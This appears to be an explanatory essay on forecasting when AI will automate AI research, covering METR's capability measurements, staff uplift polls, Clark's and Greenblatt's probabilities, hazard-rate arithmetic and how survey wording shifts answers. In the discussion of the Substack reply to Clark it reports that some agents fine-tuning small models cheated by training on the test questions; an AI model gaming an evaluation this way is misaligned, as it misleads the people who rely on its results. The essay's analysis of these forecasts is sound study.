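On 20 November METR published its latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR rates models by their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the original version of this measure was doubling every four months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

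The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

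Models did worse at work that takes judgement. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a computer can check. This is harder to do for decisions such as which research direction to pursue.

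In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested agents on a whole research project. The agents had to invent a training technique that would match the gains from a recent human paper they had never seen. They spent thousands of dollars of computing time on experiments, and their best effort achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. This is a single comparison, and the paper's technique may have been unusually hard to match.

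Anthropic's internal models may be better at such work. Its researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make important contributions by itself. METR concluded that, as of October, AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

### Other explanations for the faster rise

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in a comment on METR's findings, posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. In mid-to-late 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. The ECI scores of OpenAI's models then began to rise about twice as fast. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused this. The rate for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Perhaps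 Anthropic got the same gain from reasoning training a year later.

Epoch AI's own data support the first half of this argument. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found an acceleration in three of four measures. A one-off jump combined with a trend two to three times faster for reasoning models fitted that acceleration best. The argument could also explain METR's 1.4x, since adding OpenAI's models puts an already faster trend into the earlier period.

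If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's doubling is real but is weak evidence about the feedback loop. METR allows for part of this, because its 80% applies to the acceleration in October 2026, not to its start a year earlier. But METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI are redacted, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the alternative explanation. Their absence weakens the public case more than the width of the interval around 1.9x does.

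The shape of the rise is also in dispute. The public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos family, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz points out that the internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) refits METR's graph with both a jump and a steeper slope. In this fit, the new slope is 1.63 to 1.69 times the old one, which would be a substantial acceleration but less than a doubling.

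Companies may also tune their models to benchmarks. Constant tuning would leave the slope unchanged, but more tuning from late 2025 would steepen it. Epoch AI's fourth measure gives some reason to worry about this. It uses a machine-learning test in a setting that developers have not concentrated on, with five attempts and no outside tools, and it showed no acceleration. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for this measure, so it could have missed one. Anthropic's faster rise also appears in the ordinary ECI, so it does not come from the company's choice of benchmarks for its own version, but this does not show a similar rise in open-ended work.

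### How much weight staff reports deserve

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a claimed fourfold speed-up very unlikely, taking it to mean that employees get as much done with AI as they would without it if they worked four times as fast.

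Thomas Kwa defends a smaller number in the July note for METR. In every model he tried, the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as fast. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Cotra notes that the polls agree surprisingly well with the tenfold uplift she infers from a doubled pace. Both figures are very uncertain, so the match only weakly supports either one. METR's estimate of the pace does not depend on the polls, because it is based on measurements of AI models, not researchers.

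### Which events had happened

**Meaningful help from AI**, the loose definition used by Field and colleagues, had clearly arrived at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

**Adequacy**, the point at which AI alone would make at least some progress, had probably arrived too. The agents in Owen and Bye's test got 15% of the way without human researchers. No company has tried running its research this way, so adequacy's arrival remains a guess.

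**Parity** is harder to judge. Even a tenfold uplift would not establish it, because uplift measures what people produce with AI, while parity depends on what AI would produce without them. METR's finding about the most important parts of training suggests that Anthropic had not reached parity. Whether it had an automated coder is less clear. That depends on whether Anthropic would rather lose its software engineers or its coding agents, which only the company could answer, and it may not know.

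Full automation had not happened by autumn 2026, and neither the superhuman AI researcher nor Clark's system that builds its own successor existed. Evidence from METR, Owen and Bye, and DeepMind supports this. People were still involved in the research. At Anthropic, AI was completing about a quarter of research and development work with only high-level supervision.

**The pace had roughly doubled** at Anthropic, though the chance that the speed-up was 2x or more is close to even. Treating METR's main interval as a probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the index was rising at least twice as fast as before. METR also based its judgement on the redacted evidence, which might move that number either way. There is no comparable evidence of a doubling at DeepMind.

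A year of data is too short to confirm or rule out **self-sustaining acceleration**. The slope would have to keep rising, and a line that becomes twice as steep and then stays straight would not be enough. If progress had run at 1.5 times the old pace for six months and 2.3 times for the next six, the index would end the year exactly where a steady 1.9 times would have put it. On dprkay's reading, METR's newer trend is about 29 points a year, so the two paths would differ by at most three points, at the halfway mark. dprkay suspects that something like this happened, with a pace of around 1.5 times for much of 2026 and 2 times only recently, but also lists noise as a possible explanation.

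*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding makes continued acceleration more likely, but it does not show that AI's contribution would be enough to sustain it.

### What this leaves open for a forecast to 2029

A forecaster asked in December 2026 whether AI will at least double the pace of progress at some leading company before 2029 should give a very high probability, because Anthropic was already at or near that level with more than two years to go. Most of the remaining doubt is about measurement: whether a benchmark index counts as overall progress, whether the baseline should include the gains from reasoning training, and how long the pace has to last. Given DeepMind's report, the answer would be less certain if the question required several companies to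 reach that level.

Most of the uncertainty about full automation is over a matter of fact, whether AI will acquire the judgement it lacked on METR's open-ended tasks. Two years of rapid progress may or may not be enough for that. A forecast of self-sustaining acceleration also depends on r, which the measurements at Anthropic barely constrain. Two people could therefore accept every number METR published and still answer 95% and 20% to questions that are both worded "the loop begins by 2029".

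Some people will think the event has already happened. If a question does not say whether an earlier start counts, one of them may answer 100%, while another may assume the question is about something more dramatic and give a much lower probability.

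## How to state a probability that the loop begins by a given year

Even when forecasters agree on the event, a statement such as "there is a 40% chance of parity by 2029" doesn't specify exactly when the deadline falls or which company has to reach parity. It also gives the probability for only one date, which is consistent with many different curves of probability over time.

### Deadlines and laboratories

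"By 2029" can mean before 1 January 2029 or by 31 December 2029. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for parity is 30% under the first reading and about 40% under the second, so two people with identical beliefs could report numbers about ten points apart. The gap is wider when a forecast rises faster. Jack Clark's probability for AI that could build its own successor rises from 30% to 60% during 2028, so "by 2028" could refer to either figure.

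News reports can easily blur the date attached to a probability. In *Automating AI Research*, his newsletter essay of May 2026, Clark wrote that if pushed for "a 2027 probability" he would say 30%. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reported this as 30% "by 2027". That could mean before 2027 begins, but Clark did not expect the event in 2026. He could have meant by the end of 2027 or during 2027, and these two probabilities are nearly equal as long as he gives 2026 a very low probability.

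The probability also depends on which laboratory has to reach the threshold. FutureSearch gave a chance of about 31% that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its thresholds for machine-learning research before the end of 2027. The chance that at least one laboratory reports crossing a comparable threshold can't be lower than that, and it could be much higher. Suppose three laboratories each have a 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 20% if they always succeed or fail together, and 49% (1 − 0.8³) if their outcomes are independent. The true figure is probably in between, since the laboratories use similar methods and learn from one another. Greenblatt avoids naming a company by forecasting for "the leading AI company", whichever that is at the time.

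Some predictions lack a probability. Anthropic predicted AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by early 2027, and Redwood Research had to ask how likely the company thought this was. The company's phrase "we expect" sounds like more than 50%, but not all of its statements do.

### Cumulative probability, yearly probability and hazard

Let F(t) be the cumulative probability that the event has happened by the end of year t. The probability that it happens during that year is the amount by which the curve rises:

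yearly probability = F(t) − F(t−1)

The hazard is the probability that the event happens during the year if it has not happened before. It divides the same rise by the probability that the event was still to come when the year began:

h(t) = [F(t) − F(t−1)] / [1 − F(t−1)]

Human mortality shows the difference. A newborn has only a small chance of dying at age 95, because most people die earlier, but someone who has reached 95 has roughly a one-in-four chance of dying within the year.

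To get back from hazards to the cumulative curve, multiply together the chances of getting through each year without the event, and subtract the result from 1:

F(t) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ)

If the hazard is 13% in each of five years, the probability that the loop begins within those five years is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. Adding the five hazards would give 65%, which is wrong because each year's hazard applies only if the loop has not already begun.

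In the invented curve from the first section, the yearly probability falls from 18 points in 2028 to 8 points in 2030. The hazard falls much less, from 20% to 14%, because by 2030 the loop is more likely to have begun already. A cumulative curve keeps rising even if the forecaster thinks every year is equally risky, so the hazard is a better guide to whether they think a particular year is different.

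### Clark's 30% and 60%

Clark gave his event a 60% chance by the end of 2028 and, on the natural reading, 30% by the end of 2027. His hazard for 2028, the chance that the event happens that year if it hasn't happened already, is therefore (60 − 30) / (100 − 30), or 43%. This figure is approximate because he wrote "60%+" at the start of the essay and "~60%" at the end. If he meant 65%, the hazard is 50%. If his 30% covered 2027 alone and he gave 2026 another 5%, it is 38%.

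Most of Clark's evidence is about engineering. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a small training program. They achieved a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026, while a person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Agents were weaker at fine-tuning small models, where the best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions tuned by human researchers. Clark argues that AI advances mostly when people scale up a system, see what breaks and fix it, and that this takes little originality.

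Clark had much less evidence of originality. Mathematicians tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they thought was interesting. Clark says he doesn't expect the event in 2027 because this evidence is so limited.

BestHub's *Will AI Achieve Recursive Self‑Improvement by 2028?* reports that some commenters questioned the sharp rise from 2027 to 2028 and asked what milestone would cause it. Most of the rise needs no milestone, because the cumulative probability would have reached 51% (1 − 0.7²) even if the hazard had stayed at 30% in 2028. Only the last nine points, from 51% to 60%, depend on the hazard being higher in 2028 than in 2027.

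Even those nine points don't require a particular trigger. Someone who expects a parcel on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, with equal chances, has a hazard of one third on Monday, one half on Tuesday and 100% on Wednesday. The hazard rises only because fewer days remain. Clark's figures have the same pattern, with about 30 points in 2027 and 30 in 2028. He also has a more substantive reason to expect a rise, since larger models may become creative enough to supply new research ideas.

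The forecast's probabilities are harder to defend than the rate at which they rise from year to year. His evidence shows that AI will soon be able to do the engineering, but he says the date depends on creativity, for which he had only hints. Someone could accept all his benchmark results and still expect the loop to begin several years later than he does.

*Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, a reply to Clark on Substack, puts the probability below 10%. Assuming a constant hazard from May 2026 to the end of 2028, that is less than 4% a year, compared with 29% for Clark's 60%. The reply argues that Clark's evidence supports acceleration more strongly than autonomy. An AI that can write code and tune small models has not shown that it can choose research directions, allocate scarce compute or interpret ambiguous results. On ProgramBench, which asks for whole programs,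 no model tested had fully solved any task. Some agents fine-tuning small models had cheated by training on the test questions. In a loop without people, such errors could carry over into the next model. The supply of chips, memory and power would also limit the loop's speed.

Part of this gap comes from different definitions. The reply's definition requires control of the whole process with "near-perfect levels of reliability", while Clark's requires only a system that could plausibly build its successor. The argument about hardware mainly concerns how fast the loop would run, which is not part of Clark's event. The argument about judgement does apply to his event, and is the strongest objection to his 60%.

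Clark thinks that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in current methods, which human invention would have to overcome. His hazard should therefore drop in 2029. Suppose he is 65% confident that current methods are good enough, and 60 of those 65 percentage points fall before the end of 2028. If 2028 passes without the event, 40 points remain, and current methods are good enough in only 5 of them. The chance that current methods are good enough is then 12.5%, so his hazard for 2029 can't exceed that unless a new invention looks close.

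### Greenblatt's steadier curve

Greenblatt's forecast, published through Redwood Research in spring 2026, concerns parity, the point when AI is worth more to the leading company's research than its people are. He put the probability of parity at 7% by the end of 2026, 19% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2028, with a median in early 2031.

| Forecast | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | Hazard in 2027 | Hazard in 2028 |
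|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, AI that could build its successor | about 0% (assumed) | 30% | 60% | 30% | 43% |
| Greenblatt, parity | 7% | 19% | 30% | 13% | 14% |

Greenblatt wrote the 30% and the median himself. The 7% and 19% come from *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a machine-written summary of his post, and deserve some caution. The summary puts his median for AI that beats top experts in mid-2032, which is too early to fit the gap of roughly 3.5 years that he himself describes between medians.

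By his own figures, the probability rises from zero at the end of March 2026 to 30% at the end of 2028, which requires an average hazard of about 12% a year. Rising from 30% to 50% by early 2031 requires about 14% or 15%. So the hazard stays close to 13% and rises slightly, whether or not the summary has the first two numbers right. Another year at about 14% after 2028 brings the total to 40%, the figure for the end of 2029.

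These hazards also show how a forecast should change when a year passes without parity. If 2026 ends without parity and Greenblatt learns nothing else, his probability for the end of 2028 should fall from 30% to about 25%, which is (30 − 7) / (100 − 7). In practice he would also have learned a lot from the year's new models, and that evidence could easily change his forecast by more than this.

His caution comes partly from his own experiments. His agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects whose results were easy to check. On a hard AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. He thinks AI's taste and judgement are improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. Clark also regards originality as the main obstacle,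 but he expects AI to overcome it sooner.

### Why the most likely year can come before the median

If the hazard is constant, next year is the most likely year for the loop to begin, however low the hazard is. At a hazard of 13% a year, the probability that the loop begins is 13% in the first year, 11.3% in the second and 9.8% in the third, and the cumulative probability takes five years to reach 50%. A forecaster with this curve could truthfully call next year "the most likely year" while giving an 87% chance that the loop will not begin then.

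The scenario *AI 2027* caused this kind of confusion. Many readers took the title as a prediction that superhuman AI would probably arrive in 2027, although Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication that median had moved later, but nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it.

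There is a case for setting a scenario in the modal year. A month-by-month story tends to follow the course its writers expect, and it leaves out the unforeseeable delays that push the median later. But people remember the year in the title rather than the full probability distribution. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old mode with the new medians after the team published a new model in December 2025. Such a comparison would show a delay even if the forecasters had not changed their minds.

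Kokotajlo's later curve, which Ord describes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), shows how far apart the two can be. It is a forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that this will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range (from the date with a 10% chance to the date with a 90% chance) runs from 2027 to after 2050.

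Ord also divides the curve by US presidential terms. It gives 28% to the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later dates. The implied hazard is roughly 15% a year in the next term and 10% a year in the one after, and this decline produces the long tail of late dates.

The hazard could fall for two reasons. First, if current methods haven't worked after several more years, Clark would infer that they may be missing something important. Second, growth in compute could slow. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic questions the assumption that after 2028 compute grows only 2.35-fold a year and algorithms improve only 1.5-fold, half the earlier multiples. The forecasting team accepts in its reply that such slowdowns justify a long tail, and the reply's writer puts the 90th percentile after 2050.

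When effective compute grows more slowly, a forecaster's uncertainty about how much of it the event will take spreads over more years. As a rough illustration, suppose the plausible amounts differ by a factor of 100. At the earlier rates (4.7-fold a year for compute and 3-fold for algorithms), effective compute grows 14-fold a year and covers that range in about 1.7 years. At the later rates, it grows 3.5-fold a year and takes about 3.7 years, more than twice as long.

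Ranges around the median are lopsided. In the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the median for a superhuman coder in one of Lifland's models was 2027, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2039. "2027, give or take a few years" would have been a poor summary, because the range extends two years before the median and twelve years after it.

### The weight on "never"

A constant hazard, however small, makes the loop certain to begin eventually. Many forecasters don't believe it is certain, so their curves have to level off below 100%. Surveys often handle this by asking how likely the loop is to begin at all and when it will begin if it does, but people can easily quote the second answer without the first.

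For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether AGI would exist before 2100, as judged by a majority of the panel (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median probability was 80%. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The heading over these results omits this assumption and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

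To remove the assumption, multiply each conditional probability by the 80% chance that the event happens before 2100.

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability is only 40% in 2050, so the overall median comes later, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line puts the median about seven and a half years after 2050. The curve is probably flattening there, which would make the median slightly earlier, so about 2057 is a fair estimate.

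The calculation treats the panel as one person, although the 80% and the 2050 are medians of different sets of answers. Suppose three panellists answer 95% and 2050, 80% and 2070, and 60% and 2040. The medians are 80% and 2050, a pair that none of them gave. Researchers who have the individual answers should calculate each person's overall median and then take the median of those. They should put anyone without a median before 2100 at the late end of the list rather than leave them out.

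For near deadlines the correction is small in absolute terms. A conditional 5% by the end of 2029 becomes 4% overall. For later dates the correction is larger. It delays the year in which the overall probability reaches 25% by about three years, the median by about seven, and the 75% mark possibly by decades, because an overall 75% requires a conditional probability of almost 94%.

### Ranges such as "35 to 65%"

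A range of probabilities can describe disagreement within a group. If the middle half of 40 forecasters answered between 35% and 65%, each of the 40 may still have had an exact number in mind. The average of their answers might be 50%, but it doesn't show whether the answers cluster around 50% or fall into two separate groups.

The same range can also describe one person who doesn't have an exact number. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence, and often represent it as the set of probabilities that the person regards as compatible with the evidence. If a ticket pays a dollar when the event happens, someone with a credence of 35 to 65% would buy it for 35 cents or less and sell it for 65 cents or more. At prices in between, they might refuse to do either.

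A forecast spread over many years still gives an exact probability for every deadline. Ord recommends such "broad timelines" because informed people disagree so much that nobody should be confident of a narrow span of years. His own 80% range for transformative AI (roughly, AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific progress) runs from 3 to 100 years. Kokotajlo's range covers more than two decades, but he still gives a single probability, 28%, for the current presidential term.

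Compounding uncertainty is usually a reason to state a low probability rather than none. If ten steps must all succeed, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole chain has about an 11% chance. Some people still reject exact numbers for this subject. A commenter on the Substack reply to Clark calls it irresponsible to assign even a low probability to an event that depends on many compounding uncertainties. The commenter fairly asks for reasons, and would rather say that there is not yet reason to believe the event possible "in any determinate kind of way".

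A company that won't give a single probability still has to decide what to do. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 10%. A range of 5 to 20% includes values on both sides of that threshold, so it doesn't settle whether to buy the precaution.

Philosophers who think credences should be exact also argue that a person with an imprecise credence can pass up a sure profit. Suppose someone offers two tickets, one after the other, for 45 cents each. The first pays a dollar if the event happens, and the second pays a dollar if it doesn't, so buying both costs 90 cents and guarantees a dollar. A person with a credence of 35 to 65% may refuse each ticket because it might be worth only 35 cents. Defenders of imprecise credences can answer that the person would buy both tickets if they knew both were coming,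 and that caution about one ticket at a time is reasonable when there is little evidence.

Greenblatt gives exact numbers but says they are unstable. His forecasts changed a moderate amount in a single week just from thinking more. He still believes that rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would make them slightly worse. A number can be someone's best current guess and still be likely to change. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the spring update by Kokotajlo and colleagues.

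When one person gives a range for a probability, it is often best read as a statement of how much their estimate might change with further study. If a forecaster thinks another month of study is equally likely to leave them at 35% or 65%, their probability today should be 50%. "50%, and a month's work could easily move me by 15 points" is more informative than "35 to 65%", which readers could also mistake for the result of a survey.

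### Bets on an event that may change the value of money

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the betting account of credence in the 1920s and 1930s. On this account, having a credence largely means being ready to bet at certain odds. This works well for rain, because a dollar is worth about the same whether or not it rains. But an event that could transform the economy could also change what the winnings are worth, so the account works less well there. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raised this problem about a $1,000 bet on AI, remarking that the winnings might be worth almost nothing by then.

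The effect on the price is easy to calculate. Let v be the value of a dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. For small bets, the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens is then given by

price / (1 − price) = v × credence / (1 − credence)

If v is 1, the price equals the credence. Someone who thinks money will lose nine tenths of its value if the loop begins has a v of 0.1. With a credence of 60%, that person should pay only 13 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the loop begins by the given year. An observer who took the price as a probability would mistake this person for a sceptic.

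The error can also go the other way. If AI replaces most paid work, people may have to live on what they own, and an extra dollar could matter more than before. With a v of 2, the same person should pay 75 cents. The price of a ticket therefore depends on beliefs about both AI and money, and we can't work out either belief from the price alone.

A loan avoids part of the problem. Suppose a sceptic gives a believer $100 now, and the believer pays back a larger sum only if the event has not happened by the end of 2028. Neither then needs money to be worth anything after the event. Leaving interest aside, a believer with a credence of 60% should agree to repay up to $250, because they see a 40% chance of having to pay. A sceptic with a credence of 10% should want at least $111. Any sum in between suits both. The sceptic still has to trust the believer to pay, and the believer gains little unless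 they can use the money before the deadline.

A forecaster can avoid using money by comparing the event with a known chance. They can ask whether the event seems more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn where 60 of the 100 balls are red, then change the number of red balls until the two seem equally likely. A cash prize would bring the distortion back, because the forecaster could win on the urn in a world where money still matters, but could win on the event only in a world where it doesn't. But without a prize, the forecaster loses nothing by answering carelessly.

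## How the wording and form of a question change the answer

Two surveys can ask similar people about the same event and deadline and still get different answers because they ask in different ways. Most measurements of this effect come from surveys about AI in general, but people forecasting the feedback loop answer the same kinds of question.

### Naming the year or naming the probability

A survey can ask how likely something is by a given year, or by what year it will reach a given probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compared the two forms in 2022 and 2023 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, 15% of those contacted. Half of them saw only fixed-year questions, which usually asked for the probability that something would be possible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The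 other half saw only fixed-probability questions, which asked for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

One question was about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, the fixed-probability group put the 50% point in 2040, while the fixed-year group's probabilities implied 2057. The combined forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period of rapid progress that included the launch of ChatGPT, but that shift was still smaller than the 17-year gap between the two forms of the question.

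Nobody has established why the form of a question changes the answer, but each form may itself suggest one. People asked for the probability of an event within 10, 20 and 50 years may spread their answers across the scale, with a low number for the first date and a high one for the last, whatever the event. If they are instead asked when the probability will reach 90%, they have to imagine it getting that high.

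In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) asked people to name the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. People could also tick a box marked "never", and 28 of 170 did so for the 90% question. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages and got a median of 2075. Counting "never" as later than any date would move the median later, to about the 60th percentile of the dates given.

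The gap between the two forms also matters for near deadlines. With a constant hazard, a median 17 years away implies a 12% chance within three years, and a median 34 years away implies 6%. These figures are only illustrations, because real answers don't follow a constant hazard. But they show why a reader can't reliably work out a probability for 2029 from a survey that asked for median dates. Nobody knows yet which form is more accurate, because the dates are still in the future.

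### All tasks or all occupations

The description of the event made an even larger difference. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In all three surveys, the researchers' answers for occupations and for tasks were decades apart, even though an occupation consists largely of tasks and machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one.

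| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two questions differed in more than one word. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This probably drew their attention to the jobs that are hardest to automate. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

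Both definitions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) misread the occupation question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Such a requirement would explain some of the gap. If people who study these surveys can make that mistake, some respondents probably made it too.

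The same effect could change forecasts about AI research. "AI can do every task in AI research" and "AI can replace AI researchers" sound equivalent, but the second may make people think of everything their colleagues do that no list of tasks includes. The survey asked about AI researchers as an occupation, so its date may be late for this reason.

### Asking whether an argument is right

Grace and colleagues also asked about the feedback loop. Respondents read an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this could make progress more than ten times faster in under five years. They then judged how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. In both 2022 and 2023 the median answer was "even chance" (41% to 60%).

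The argument only describes what the loop could do after AI has taken over nearly all research. Someone who thinks the loop could cause an intelligence explosion, but expects a shortage of chips to prevent one, can still call the argument broadly correct. This result therefore does not mean there is a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion.

When the same survey asked about events, the short-term probabilities were much lower. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance within 30 years. For AI vastly better than humans in all professions, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within 30. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. Müller and Bostrom asked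 a similar question about vastly better AI a decade earlier and also found a two-year median of 10%, so researchers do not seem to have changed their minds much about how quickly such AI would follow.

All of these answers are conditional on AI having already reached a very high level, so none of them gives a probability for a calendar year. A forecast for 2029 also has to include the chance that AI reaches that level in time.

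### Percentages and odds

Asking for odds instead of a percentage can change people's answers about very unlikely events. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction by 2100. Yarrow Bouchard reports in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds, a 750,000-fold difference. People who answered in odds also saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the notation from the effect of the examples.

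Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers may be less prone to such large swings because of their quantitative training. The effect is also unlikely to turn a forecast of 60% into one of 6%. It is a bigger problem for short deadlines and for sceptics. Someone who sees almost no chance that the loop will begin next month may type 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero. If they gave the same answer every month, their forecasts would imply an 11% chance over a year. Asking for odds would let them give a smaller number, but the examples might then pull the answer too low.

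### How LEAP asks its questions

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to try to avoid many of these problems. It has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. A total of 339 experts completed at least one of them, of whom 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part.

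Only 20 of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so most of the panel judges the loop from outside. Staff of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. The institute weights the answers to correct for such differences, which hardly changes the results. Weighting can't correct for differences of opinion unrelated to the characteristics the institute records.

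Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year. For yes-or-no events, panellists give a probability by each of several dates. For quantities, they usually give three estimates for each date: a middle one, a low one with a 25% chance that the true value is lower, and a high one with a 25% chance that it is higher. These ranges help separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. In the first three surveys, each accounted for about half of the variation. Panellists also write down their reasons, and can win prizes for accuracy.

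Questions whose answers the institute can check are often narrower than what readers want to know. For example, its survey in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* asked for the best score that AI would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The institute can check that score, but a high one would not show that research was accelerating.

The questions come with background information, which helps panellists with topics outside their speciality but can also steer their answers. When the institute asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it showed panellists a current figure of 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18%. An expert who reached 18% by assuming ninefold growth would have answered 37% if shown the later figure, while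 one who thought directly about 2030 might still have answered 18%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that giving everyone the same background also makes their errors less independent. They have tested the effects of default settings and the order of options, and have planned further experiments on wording.

### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, which comes closest to the feedback loop, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

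Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. In LEAP's case, the share also depends on how well the panel will judge the evidence in 2030. The table shows three invented panellists who all expect the same average share, despite having very different beliefs about AI.

| What the panellist expects of the panel | Probability of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Average share |
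|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone will agree and be right | 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Many will overrate AI | 10% | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| Half will miss rapid progress | 60% | 50% | 0% | 30% |

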